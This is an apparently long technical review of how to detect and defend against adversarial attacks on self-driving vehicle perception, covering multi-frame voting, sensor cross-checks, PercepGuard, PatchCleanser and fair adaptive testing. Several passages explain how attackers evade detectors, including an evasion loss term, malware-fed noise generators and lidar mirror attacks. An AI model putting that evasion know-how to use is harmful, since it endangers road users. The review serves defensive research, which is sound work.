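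Patch detectors, by contrast, can miss noise that covers the whole image evenly, because no region stands out. They may also react to harmless graphics. Number plates, advertisements and road signs are designed to stand out, and on a grey road the most unusual window could well be the stop sign. PatchBlock simplifies such a window without removing it, so the network could often still read the sign, whereas a program that blacks out the window would hide the sign as effectively as an attacker could.

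Attackers can exploit the resemblance. Kumar and Agarwal mention adversarial patches made to look like QR codes so that they seem less suspicious. A detector that flags every QR code would react to many delivery vans and posters, but if it learned to ignore QR codes, attackers could use them to hide patches.

### Flagging an image and repairing it

Kernel density, PERT and Metzen and colleagues' network only flag an image, whereas PatchBlock returns a repaired image and raises no alarm. PatchBlock's 77.9% is the share of labels that were correct after the repair, so it cannot be compared with the reconstruction detector for driving's 93%, which is the share of attacked frames it detected.

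Autoencoders can clean images or detect adversarial ones. *DriveGuard* (Papachristodoulou, 2021) uses an autoencoder to rebuild camera images before another network labels every pixel as road, car and so on. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small one to remove noise from pictures of vehicles so that an object detector can find them again. Both autoencoders could also flag adversarial images if someone added a threshold for the reconstruction error.

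Repairing the image lets the vehicle keep driving normally, which is useful when most alarms are likely to be false. But when a repair fails, the vehicle gets no warning and has no reason to slow down. With the patch and PatchBlock, ViT-16 mislabelled about six more images in every hundred than it did on clean images. A developer could add a warning by running the network on both the original and the repaired image and comparing the labels. On the Orin Nano, that would add 70 to 110 milliseconds per image to the 320 that PatchBlock already needs.

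## Checks across frames, cameras and other sensors

A vehicle approaching a stop sign records it in dozens of frames, often with more than one camera, and may also measure it with lidar or radar. A detector can compare these observations to correct a single error by majority vote or to find contradictions. How much this helps depends on whether an attack disturbs the observations separately or all in the same way.

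### Majority votes over several frames

The simplest way to use several frames is to run a single-image detector on each and take a vote. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) does this with VisionGuard\*. The method runs the detector VisionGuard on every frame in a sliding window and flags the sign if at least half of the frames look adversarial. VisionGuard compares the classifier's outputs for an image and a brightened copy, but any other single-image detector could take its place. The vote itself takes about 10 microseconds.

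Suppose that a detector judges 80% of frames correctly and that its errors are independent. A vote over five frames is correct if at least three of the five judgements are, and the probability of that is

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421

The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose exactly three or four correct frames out of five. Voting raises the accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. But it amplifies whichever answer is more common, so it makes a detector that is usually wrong even less accurate. If only 40% of the single judgements are correct, the vote is correct 31.7% of the time.

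Kaur and colleagues also prove that if the errors are independent and the accuracy p on single frames is above 50%, a vote over L frames beats a single frame whenever

L > 2 · [ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

For an accuracy of 80%, this requires 13 frames. The condition is very cautious, because the exact calculation gives 89.6% with only three. (The paper's own examples, 40.24 frames for an accuracy of 60% and 4.69 for 90%, are half of what the formula gives, so a factor of 2 probably went missing.)

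### One sticker in many frames

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because every frame shows the same sticker on the same sign. If brightening hardly changes that sticker, VisionGuard will make the same mistake repeatedly.

Suppose the detector flags 95% of frames for four out of five sticker designs and only 20% for the fifth, which averages 80% over all attacked frames. A five-frame majority vote catches 99.9% of the first four designs and 5.8% of the fifth, or 81.1% overall. Voting therefore gains about one percentage point, instead of the fourteen it would gain if every frame had an independent 80% chance of being flagged.

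To test the method, Kaur and colleagues filmed stop, yield and "speed limit 35" signs with a smartphone in daylight, some clean and some with stickers. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average, ran at 30 frames a second and began about 15 metres from the sign. The table gives the share of frames that VisionGuard* judged correctly, for the two sign classifiers from the earlier VisionGuard tests:

| Classifier and sign | One frame | Window of 10 | Window of 30 | All frames so far |
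|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, clean stop | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| LISA-CNN, clean speed limit | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| LISA-CNN, clean yield | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked speed limit | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| LISA-CNN, attacked yield | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| GTSRB-CNN, clean stop | 85.8% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
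| GTSRB-CNN, attacked stop | 77.2% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 97.2% |

Voting across frames usually helped, but much less than it would have if errors were independent. With 87.4% accuracy per frame, a vote over ten independent frames would be correct more than 99% of the time. For clean stop signs, voting was actually correct 88.6% of the time. For attacked yield signs, using all the earlier frames gave a worse result than using one.

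The camera also moved slowly, covering 15 metres in 12 seconds, which is walking pace. A car at 15 metres per second covers that distance in one second, or 30 frames, so the last column describes more frames than a car would usually get. But 30 frames from a moving car would span a wider range of distances and angles than 30 filmed at walking pace, so their errors might be less alike.

The researchers applied the same voting procedure to two other single-image detectors. One smooths an image by an amount that depends on its entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and checks whether the label changes. On attacked speed limit signs, it was right in only 34% of single frames, and including all earlier frames in the vote lowered its accuracy to 11.2%. On attacked stop signs with GTSRB-CNN, voting raised its accuracy from 86.0% to 98.3%, slightly better than VisionGuard*. A designer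 would have to know in advance that a detector is right on most frames for a given sign and sticker, and an attacker can choose a sticker that makes it wrong on most of them.

### What a perfect tracker hides

Kaur and colleagues assume a perfect tracker, so every image in the window shows the same sign. Their videos came close to meeting this assumption because each contained only one sign. A YOLO v3 object detector, trained on clean signs, found the frames that contained the sign.

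On a real street, a tracker may confuse an attacked stop sign with a clean sign beside it, and images of the clean sign then weaken the vote. If the object detector finds a sign in only half of the frames, a window of ten images takes twenty frames to fill. If a patch hides the sign from the detector completely, there are no images to vote on.

*PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor for perception systems that treats gaps in detection between frames as a warning. One of its rules requires any object detected with high confidence, unless it is near the edge of the image, to have also been detected with high confidence in the previous frame. Another requires the object's bounding box to overlap its previous box by more than 30%. These rules need no examples of attacks, but an object detector's ordinary misses would also break the first one.

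### Three cameras and two successive frames

AD², Sahu and colleagues' detector for end-to-end systems, needs no tracker because it compares the camera images directly. It receives six images at a time: the current frames from the left, centre and right cameras, and the frames each took 50 milliseconds earlier. The cameras' fields of view overlap.

A small residual network (a convolutional network whose layers add corrections to their input) reduces each image to a list of 64 numbers. Two transformer blocks then compare these lists by calculating how relevant each one is to the others and mixing their contents accordingly. The first block compares the three cameras at the same moment, so information from the left camera can combine directly with information from the right. The second joins the information from all three cameras and compares the current moment with the previous one.

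Each block also contains an extra list, learned during training, to hold a summary of the comparison. A final layer uses the result to give the current frame alone one of four labels: benign, blur, ghost objects or coloured strips. The data included pairs in which an attacked frame came before a clean one. The correct label for those pairs was benign, so the network could not succeed by flagging every abrupt change.

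Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another, and it labelled all of them correctly. AD² has 1.1 million parameters and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation graphics processor. On a computer 50 times slower, it would take 8 of the 50 milliseconds between frames.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle unfamiliar attacks, because training and testing used the same three attacks, simulator and driving system. Only the route differed. The test included 1,780 benign samples. If they were independent, a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.17% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Samples from one route resemble each other, so the test is even weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than this calculation suggests.

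The paper does not test AD² without its transformer blocks, so it is also unclear how much comparing cameras and frames contributed. A rival detector, CyberDet, scored 98.1% on the same test. It feeds differences computed from the input image into a larger residual network with 23.5 million parameters. So the three attacks leave traces that a network can usually recognise without blocks designed to check consistency.

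Two other methods in the comparison look for unusual images without learning what the attacks look like. They flagged all the blurred samples as attacks, but also nearly all the clean ones. The better results in this comparison evidently owe much to training on known attacks.

Comparing cameras should be most useful when an attacker reaches only one of them, for example with a lamp. In Sahu and colleagues' example pictures, the interference covers the images from all three cameras with strips. Stickers are harder to detect by comparing images because they are part of the real scene, so two cameras or two successive frames show the same stickered sign. AD²'s tests did not include stickers or patches.

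### Motion that fits the label

A detector can also check whether an object behaves like the kind of object the network has labelled it as. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) built such a detector, PercepGuard, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. If the car is driving at 40 mph and an object labelled as a person stays in the centre of the picture, the object is probably the vehicle ahead.

PercepGuard reads the tracker's output and ignores the pixels. For each frame i, the tracker supplies a box bᵢ, which consists of the position of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, updates that memory g with each new box:

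gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

A final layer turns the memory into a label, such as car or pedestrian. Once PercepGuard has processed enough frames, it raises an alarm if this label differs from the object detector's. The network learns only the shape and movement of the boxes around cars and people, not what they look like.

The main training data came from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of American dashcam videos, and covered bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On clean data, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of the tracked objects in this collection and 8% in a second collection from the CARLA simulator. The attackers inserted patches that made the object detector label a car as a person. When they did not try to evade PercepGuard, it flagged 99.6% to 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the size of the patch.

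Man and colleagues found that PercepGuard's accuracy levels off after four or five frames, which they describe as a delay of 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But both of their video collections have only five frames a second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time. PercepGuard might still work at 30 frames a second, but bounding boxes move much less in 0.17 seconds, and the tests did not include video at that rate.

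The researchers also tested PercepGuard on real vehicles. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam, through a parking garage and, at night, along a campus street. In other runs, they projected images onto the truck from the following car's dashboard. The images were either adversarial patches or ordinary photographs of people and stop signs. PercepGuard, which also received the car's speed, flagged 43 of 45 attacks when the team analysed the recordings afterwards. In the two it missed, the truck displayed people and both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

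The photographs contain no computed noise, so a detector that searches for unusual pixels or features may miss them. NIC, a rival method that checks for unusual activity inside the classifier, failed to detect attacks that used photographs. PercepGuard caught nearly all of them because the objects' motion did not fit their labels, as when a "person" travelled at the speed of a truck or a "stop sign" moved away.

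Motion is much less informative about signs. A stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still at the roadside, so PercepGuard cannot detect when stickers make the classifier mistake one for the other. Man and colleagues describe a method by Gürel and colleagues (2021) that suits this case better because it checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape fit its label. A stop sign, for instance, must be an octagon. Stickers that change the classifier's answer usually leave the sign's outline intact, so this check could flag an octagonal sign labelled "speed limit 45".

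PercepGuard cannot detect attacks that hide an object either, since an object without boxes has no track to examine. It also has trouble when the label is correct and only the box is wrong. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts the boxes of other vehicles slightly so that the driving software mispredicts where they will go. PercepGuard flagged 4 of the 400 attacked scenes, which is lower than its false alarm rate on clean tracks, though the two figures count different things. The umbrella that Xie and colleagues used against drones has a similar advantage because they designed it to make the box around the person change consistently over time.

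PercepGuard performed worse in outsiders' tests than in its developers' tests on the attacks it was built to detect. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) constructed 147 sequences in which cars were misread as pedestrians, and PercepGuard achieved an F1 score of 0.781 out of a maximum of 1. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The test may not have been fully fair to PercepGuard, because the paper proposes a competing defence, which scored between 0.812 and 0.834, and acknowledges that such sequences are difficult to make. The group that built PercepGuard has since developed another detector, which Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) describe in *VOGUES* as validating an object through its estimated components.

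### Comparing the camera with lidar and radar

A printed pattern that fools a camera does not normally change the distances a lidar measures. If the camera detects no obstacle but the lidar detects one 20 metres ahead, the disagreement is a reason for the vehicle to slow down. This check covers the hidden objects that PercepGuard misses, which is why Man and colleagues recommend it.

The vehicle has to compare the sensors' readings explicitly, because a driving network that only combines them can still fail when the camera image is bad, as happened in Sahu and colleagues' blur test.

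Sensors also disagree without an attack. Sahu and colleagues note that radar reflects strongly from metal but passes through wood almost unimpeded. Lidar has gaps between its scanning layers, detects dark and mirror-like surfaces poorly and works less well in bad weather. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss 2% of the objects within range, they will disagree on about 3.9% of those objects. A check that compares sensors has to tolerate some disagreement, which makes a brief attack harder to detect.

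Attackers may also target the lidar itself. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes mirror attacks that can hide a real object from a lidar or make a nonexistent one appear. It proposes a monitor that continuously compares the lidar's detections with those of cameras or radar and flags mismatches, such as an object that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera's. It also warns that a naive version could raise dangerous false alarms.

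A thermal camera gave clearer evidence in the same study, and the researchers found it effective in both scenarios they tried. Where the lidar reported a phantom object, the thermal camera would measure only the background temperature. The two sensors measure different physical properties, so a mirror that redirects a laser beam does not also reproduce a car's heat signature.

A vehicle can check its lidar data for consistency over time before using it to check the camera. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where each object should be from its earlier motion and looks for detections that do not match, such as a fake car that appears suddenly. The prototype reached a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% against fake cars, at 41 frames a second. It had not yet been adapted to smaller objects such as pedestrians.

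*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* points out that only the camera can read traffic signs and find lane markings, so a car has no second sensor to check these results against. A lidar may confirm that there is a flat plate on a pole, but not that it says "stop". The method therefore compares the outputs of two networks on the same camera image, but an attack that damages the image badly enough could mislead both in the same way.

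### Attacks on two or more sensors

Comparing two sensors' detections raises no alarm if both miss the same object. Man and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues (2021) on attacks that make an object invisible to both camera and lidar. Adding radar would help only if it could detect the object, which is much more likely for a metal object than a wooden one.

Man and colleagues measured a related effect in simulation. They gave PercepGuard two extra inputs, the car's own speed from a speed sensor and the other object's relative speed from a lidar. Two cars travelling at 30 mph hardly move relative to each other, so an attacker who makes the front car's box taller and narrower can make it resemble a pedestrian seen from a stopped car. The pedestrian becomes implausible when PercepGuard's inputs show that its own car is travelling at 30 mph.

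They then let attackers who knew the detector manipulate different combinations of sensors. The last column gives the share of all objects that the attackers got misclassified without an alarm:

| Sensors under attack | Misclassifications flagged | Attacks that succeeded undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
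| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Losing the lidar hardly mattered, because the size of an object's bounding box already indicates whether the object is getting closer, but nothing in the boxes can replace the speed sensor, so losing it mattered much more. A second sensor therefore protects the vehicle only to the extent that it adds information the camera lacks.

With all three under attack, PercepGuard still flagged almost three quarters of the misclassifications. Attacking the speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle, and the attacker would have to synchronise all three manipulations precisely. Man and colleagues consider this extremely difficult. Malware inside the vehicle could alter all the readings at once far more easily, but they exclude such an attacker from their study.

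The speed sensor is useful here because it measures the car, not the scene. A map has a similar advantage, since a roadside sticker or mirror cannot change it. Man and colleagues suggest adding road layouts, speed limits and nearby buildings from maps to PercepGuard's inputs, but they did not test this. A map could contradict a camera reading of "speed limit 45" at a junction with a permanent stop sign, which neither lidar nor radar can do. It would help less with temporary signs at roadworks, and the car would need a trustworthy position to look up the right junction.

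## Attackers who know the detector

Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard against attackers who knew how it worked. The attackers in the VisionGuard and AD² tests did not know how those detectors worked, so the results cover only attackers who design an image to fool the driving network and ignore the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that attackers who knew how ten published detectors worked could defeat all of them.

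### What near-perfect detection would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a way to judge a detector's results without attacking it. He treats the detector and the classifier it protects as one system that outputs either a label or an alarm for each image. The distance between two images is given by a measure such as the largest change to any pixel value. The system is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either raises an alarm or still gives the correct label.

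Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust at distance ε/2, for at least as large a share of images. Suppose the detector is robust up to 8 brightness levels, and an attacker changes a stop sign x by up to 4 levels to get x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂. If there is no alarm, the label is correct, because 4 is less than 8. If there is an alarm, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is among them. Any accepted image x′ satisfies

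d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4 + 4 = 8

so it is within the distance at which the detector is robust, and its label must be "stop". Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes the classifier far too slow to use in a car. Each of the 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can take nine different levels within the allowed range, so the number of images to search has more than 143,000 digits. But the classifier still gives developers of detectors a way to check their claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, either its developers have made an unrecognized breakthrough in classification or the results do not hold against every attack.

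Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave error rates at a fixed threshold, he estimated the robust accuracy as

100% − false positives − missed attacks − the classifier's ordinary errors

For one detector on CIFAR-10, this comes to 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at half the distance. Another detector's results implied 75%, while the best classifier reached 30%. The gap was smaller for two detectors covered earlier. Results for Xu and colleagues' squeezers on ImageNet implied 67%, against 54% for the best classifier, and those for Feinman and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 implied 43%, against 36%. In all, the results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known.

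This does not prove the 12 results wrong, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust. Tramèr considers that unlikely, since evidence suggests that robustness is limited by the amount of training data rather than by computation. The more ordinary explanation is that most of the developers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as covering all attacks. Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees, which cannot overstate their robustness, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4 levels and a certified detector reached 37% at 8.

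AD²'s perfect score is therefore believable for three known attacks. If it held for every change of up to 8 levels, AD² and an accurate classifier would together imply a classifier that is almost always right despite any change of up to 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% against changes of that size, on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

The theorem does not cover stickers and patches. Its proof needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Patch size does not satisfy it. Suppose one attacked image has a 50-pixel patch at the left edge and another has one at the right edge. Each differs from the clean image by a 50-pixel square, but the smallest square containing all the differences between the two attacked images spans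 the whole picture. The comparison with known image classifiers also gives no reason to doubt a detector that uses lidar or a speed sensor, since those classifiers never had that information.

### Fifty milliseconds for the attacker

Kantaros and colleagues argue that a moving vehicle protects itself by leaving attackers too little time. Someone who alters the image stream has to compute new noise at least as fast as the camera delivers frames, and an attack that must also pass the detector takes longer to compute. They measured how long ordinary attacks, which ignore the detector, took per image on a 2.4 GHz server processor. The last column converts the ImageNet times into frames at 20 frames a second:

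| Attack | CIFAR-10 picture | ImageNet picture | Frames that pass meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.0017 s | 0.17 s | 3.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.11 s | 8.46 s | 169 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.01 s | 16.39 s | 328 |

On this processor, none of the attacks can keep up with the camera on large pictures, and neither can VisionGuard, which needs 80 milliseconds per ImageNet picture. If we assume a faster processor for the defender, we can also assume one for the attacker. The fast gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so hardware that runs a driving network in real time could probably run this attack at close to the same rate. The other two attacks would have to run about 170 and 330 times faster, or the attacker would have to use fewer steps and accept a cruder result.

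Image size affects the speed of an attack as much as hardware does. The traffic signs in the group's own AdvNet collection are 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10 pictures. At that size, the fast gradient method took less than 2 milliseconds on the slow processor, so an attacker who alters only the part of the frame containing the sign has plenty of time.

Malware can also carry noise computed weeks earlier, and the timings don't apply to such attacks. Shapira and colleagues' phantom objects come from a single pattern that works on any frame, and the operator who hijacked the wheeled robot chose from patches prepared in advance.

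### Training the attack beforehand

An attacker can also train a network in advance to produce new noise for each frame. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) do this in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, which Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model* summarises. They attack a vehicle that follows an object by keeping the object's bounding box in the centre of the picture. Their malware can read and alter the images before they reach the object detector, YOLOv5.

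The attack has three trained parts and needs no repeated optimisation during the drive. The first chooses where a false box should appear to lead the vehicle astray, and learns this by trial and error in a simulator. The second, a generator, takes the current frame and the chosen position and produces noise meant to erase the real boxes and create the false one. The third predicts how well the noise will work and leaves the frame unchanged if it is unlikely to succeed, which makes the attack harder to notice.

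For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional attack that started afresh on each picture and needed about a second for it, on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. Each entry in the table is the collision rate over 50 simulated runs:

| Simulated task | No attack | Conventional attack | Trained attack, every frame | Trained attack, selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 0% | 0% | 76% | 52% |
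| Driving among cars and trucks | 0% | 0% | 36% | 20% |
| Following a car | 0% | 30% | 74% | 76% |
| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 4% | 2% | 10% |

The version that chose when to attack altered between 43% and 73% of frames. In traffic, where the vehicle used a multi-object tracker, the attack was meant to make the car fall more than 50 metres behind. The attackers' score for that more than doubled, but the collision rate hardly changed. Yoon and colleagues also say the conventional attack was as effective as theirs once its noise was more than four times as strong. They seem to mean in the traffic test, and if so, speed was not the only thing limiting the conventional attack.

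They then tried the method on a real DJI Tello, a miniature drone, as it followed a bottle around an office. The drone sent its pictures over wifi to a desktop computer, where the attack continued to learn during the flight. After ten minutes the drone crashed. They report one crash and no success rate, and the attack used a desktop's computing power, which malware on a small drone would not have. Fu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Ad2Attack*, also generate noise during flight, to attack the networks that drones use to track a target.

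Neither attack had to get past a detector. But a trained generator does most of its computation before the drive, which weakens the argument that attackers lack time during it. An attacker who knew the detector could penalise alarms during training, and the generator would take no longer to process each frame. It is not known whether it would still steer the vehicle as well.

### Stickers have no deadline

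Kantaros and colleagues acknowledge that attackers compute physical attacks offline, but they exclude attackers who know the detector from their sticker tests as well. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) needed about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics card to compute one patch. A camera running at 20 frames a second captures 252,000 frames in that time, but an attacker who wants to print a poster can spend an afternoon computing the patch beforehand.

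Attackers can also move the patch. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, a 2023 study of attacks on camera-guided drones, the attacker computes a patch beforehand, prints it and attaches it to a second drone, which flies into the victim's camera view. A drone can carry only a few patches, so each has to work at several positions in the camera image.

To get past a detector, the attacker adds its suspicion score to the quantity that the sticker's design has to minimise:

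J(f(x*), y*) + c · max(0, s(x*) − τ)

The first term is the usual loss for the wrong label y\*. In the second, s is the detector's score, τ its threshold and c a weight. This penalty is zero when the image passes the detector. With VisionGuard's threshold of 0.43, a sticker that scores 0.565 gets a penalty of 0.135·c. The attacker then looks for a design that keeps its wrong label when the image is brightened. Each step now has to process both the original and the brightened image, so the computation might take seven hours instead of three and a half.

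A sticker designed to evade VisionGuard may still fail, because it has to survive the detector's brightening as well as printing, distance and changing light. Kantaros and colleagues have not published a test of VisionGuard against such stickers, so its results against stickers apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

### Sound and radio waves are hard to aim

Sahu and colleagues expect AD² to be hard to evade for a different reason. An attacker who uses sound or electromagnetic signals does not set pixel values directly. To produce blur or coloured strips that AD² accepts, the attacker would need very precise signals, and these would be subject to interference from background noise and stray electromagnetic waves.

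This is a better argument than the one about time, because it rests on limits of the attacker's equipment that a faster computer would not remove. But it doesn't cover the ghost objects in AD²'s tests, which malware can shape pixel by pixel. The attacker may also need less precision than the argument assumes, since somebody with a loudspeaker could try a few dozen settings and keep one that AD² misses. Sahu and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work.

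### Proofs against patches

A defence against patches of limited size can come with a proof that holds whatever the attacker knows. The masking detectors described earlier raise an alarm when hiding part of the picture changes the label. An attacker can keep that alarm on permanently, which is a serious problem for a driverless car. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) also recovers the correct label, by masking the picture twice.

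As before, at least one mask has to cover the whole patch. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. *PatchCURE* (2023) explains this rule with a picture reduced to a single row. If the row has 12 pixels, the patch is up to 3 pixels wide and the masks start 3 pixels apart, then the masks must be 5 pixels wide and four of them are enough. Mask A hides pixels 1 to 5, B hides 4 to 8, C hides 7 to 11, and D, moved back to fit within the row, hides 8 to 12.

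Now suppose that the row shows a stop sign with a patch on pixels 5 to 7. Only B hides the patch completely. The classifier might give these answers:

| First mask | Label with one mask | Labels after adding each second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speed limit | Not needed | Majority |
| B | Stop | Stop every time | Accept "stop" |
| C | Speed limit | Not needed | Majority |
| D | Yield | "Stop" when B is added, "yield" otherwise | Reject "yield" |

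PatchCleanser tests the labels that disagree with the majority, "stop" and "yield". It keeps the mask that produced each label and adds every other mask in turn. Mask B, which produced "stop", covers the patch, so the label stays the same whichever mask is added. The "yield" label came from mask D, which leaves the patch visible, so it changes when B is added. PatchCleanser therefore outputs "stop", although most of the first labels were wrong. If both minority labels had changed under a second mask, it would have output the majority label.

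The guarantee holds for any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. For such a picture, the mask that hides the patch always leads to a unanimous correct answer. If another mask produces a wrong label, at least one second-round mask gives the correct label instead.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly. For 62.1% of the pictures, the researchers proved that no square patch covering 2% of the pixels would change the correct answer. Earlier defences of this kind that also recovered the label classified only about 55% of clean pictures correctly. As *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains, the certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the classifier may also resist many patches on the remaining pictures. A car cannot check whether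 the guarantee covers a given frame, because the check requires the correct label.

Two per cent is also small for a traffic sign, a square of about 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, which would probably cover more than that in a picture showing only the sign. No mask can help against a poster over the whole sign. Xiang and colleagues also analyse two patches and other shapes, but the 62.1% figure is for a single square.

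The other obstacle is computing time. In the earlier example with 36 masks and 10 milliseconds per pass, a single disagreeing mask would add a second round of 35 passes and bring the total to 0.71 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels more than 10 metres in that time. An attacker could try to lengthen the delay with a patch that causes many disagreements. If 12 of the 36 masks disagreed, PatchCleanser might need 456 passes, or about 4.6 seconds. Running many passes at once on a graphics processor would shorten all these times.

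The designer can use fewer masks if they are larger. Nine masks of 96 by 96 pixels would cover any patch of 32 by 32, with a quarter of the computation for clean pictures. Each would hide 18% of the picture instead of 8%, so the classifier would more often misclassify pictures with two masks applied, and the guarantee would cover fewer pictures.

PatchCleanser also requires each picture to have a single label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats it as the best certified defence for such pictures, and extends the method to classifiers that assign several labels. Driving software usually needs boxes around objects too. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, moves a window across the image and uses a patch-resistant classifier to judge whether each part contains an object. It raises an alarm if the classifier finds an object where the object detector has drawn no box. ObjectSeeker,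 which Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues published in 2022, makes copies of the picture, each with everything on one side of a line hidden. It runs the object detector on all the copies and merges the boxes, so a cyclist can still appear in a copy that hides the patch. This works without assuming a patch size, but the detector has to run again for every copy.

Both proofs concern patches that hide objects. They would be useful for pedestrians, whom a tracker protects poorly, but less useful for a car that remembers signs, because a fake sign is probably more dangerous to it than a hidden one.

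### Successive rounds of patch and defence

Without a proof, a developer can retrain the network on the latest patches, and the attacker then computes new ones. Bayer and colleagues repeated this cycle for several rounds with YOLOv10 and patches that hide people. After each round they tested every version of the network against patches from every round, all of them left out of training.

Plain grey squares in place of the patches lowered the average precision for people from 0.59 to 0.52, so any loss below 0.52 comes from the pattern itself. When the network trained on one new patch per round and no old ones, that loss averaged 0.10 across all pairings of network and patch. Training on three new patches per round helped against the newest patches, but the networks then did worse against those from the round before. Training on the new patches had partly undone the defence against the old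 ones. Including all earlier patches in the training fixed this.

Even then, retraining only partly restored performance, and patches made against retrained networks were on average more damaging than those from the first round. Retraining barely affected accuracy on clean pictures, which stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 in the reported versions.

Five rounds of retraining are too few to show whether the defence eventually catches up, and Bayer and colleagues make no claim either way. They pasted the patches into image files and tested only the detection of people, and they warn that other settings might produce stronger patches. They tested an object detector, but a network trained to recognise attacks would probably face the same cycle of new attacks and retraining. A high score against older patches would not show how well that network detects a patch designed to evade it.

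### What a fair adaptive test must include

The attacker in such a test has to know the detector, including its threshold, and optimise against it directly. Running a standard attack on the driving network and then checking whether the detector flags the image is not enough. Details of the detector can also weaken the attack and make the defence look stronger than it is. If the detector uses JPEG compression, for example, the compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded values. The gradient through this step is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows gradients would stall. The tester needs to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing the attack, and then run the finished image through the real detector.

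Defences that use random numbers need similar care, and Tramèr notes that they are notoriously hard to evaluate. In a fair test of AdROD, the attacker would know how it generates random variants of the object detector, but not the random numbers it uses, and would design one patch that works on average over many variants.

The time a test gives the attacker should depend on the route of attack. For noise computed during the drive, a time limit per frame is reasonable if the tester states the hardware and also tries a noise generator trained beforehand. For anything printed, the attacker should get days, and the tester should print the new design and film it from a moving vehicle. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that most defences for small drones have been tested only on fixed image collections and in controlled laboratory conditions.

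An attack should count as successful if the vehicle's software gets the wrong answer and the detector raises no alarm, which is how Man and colleagues counted in their tests of PercepGuard. A paper evaluating a detector should report the rates of false positives and missed attacks at the same threshold, because Tramèr's comparison requires both and cannot be made from an AUC alone.

The test should also include changes so large that no detector could withstand them. If the attacker still fails, something is wrong with the attack. One of the 14 detectors was reported to miss at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the altered images were a distance of 8.9 from the originals. That is much more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so the attacker could have replaced a 3 with a real picture of an 8.

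## False alarms and what the vehicle does after an alarm

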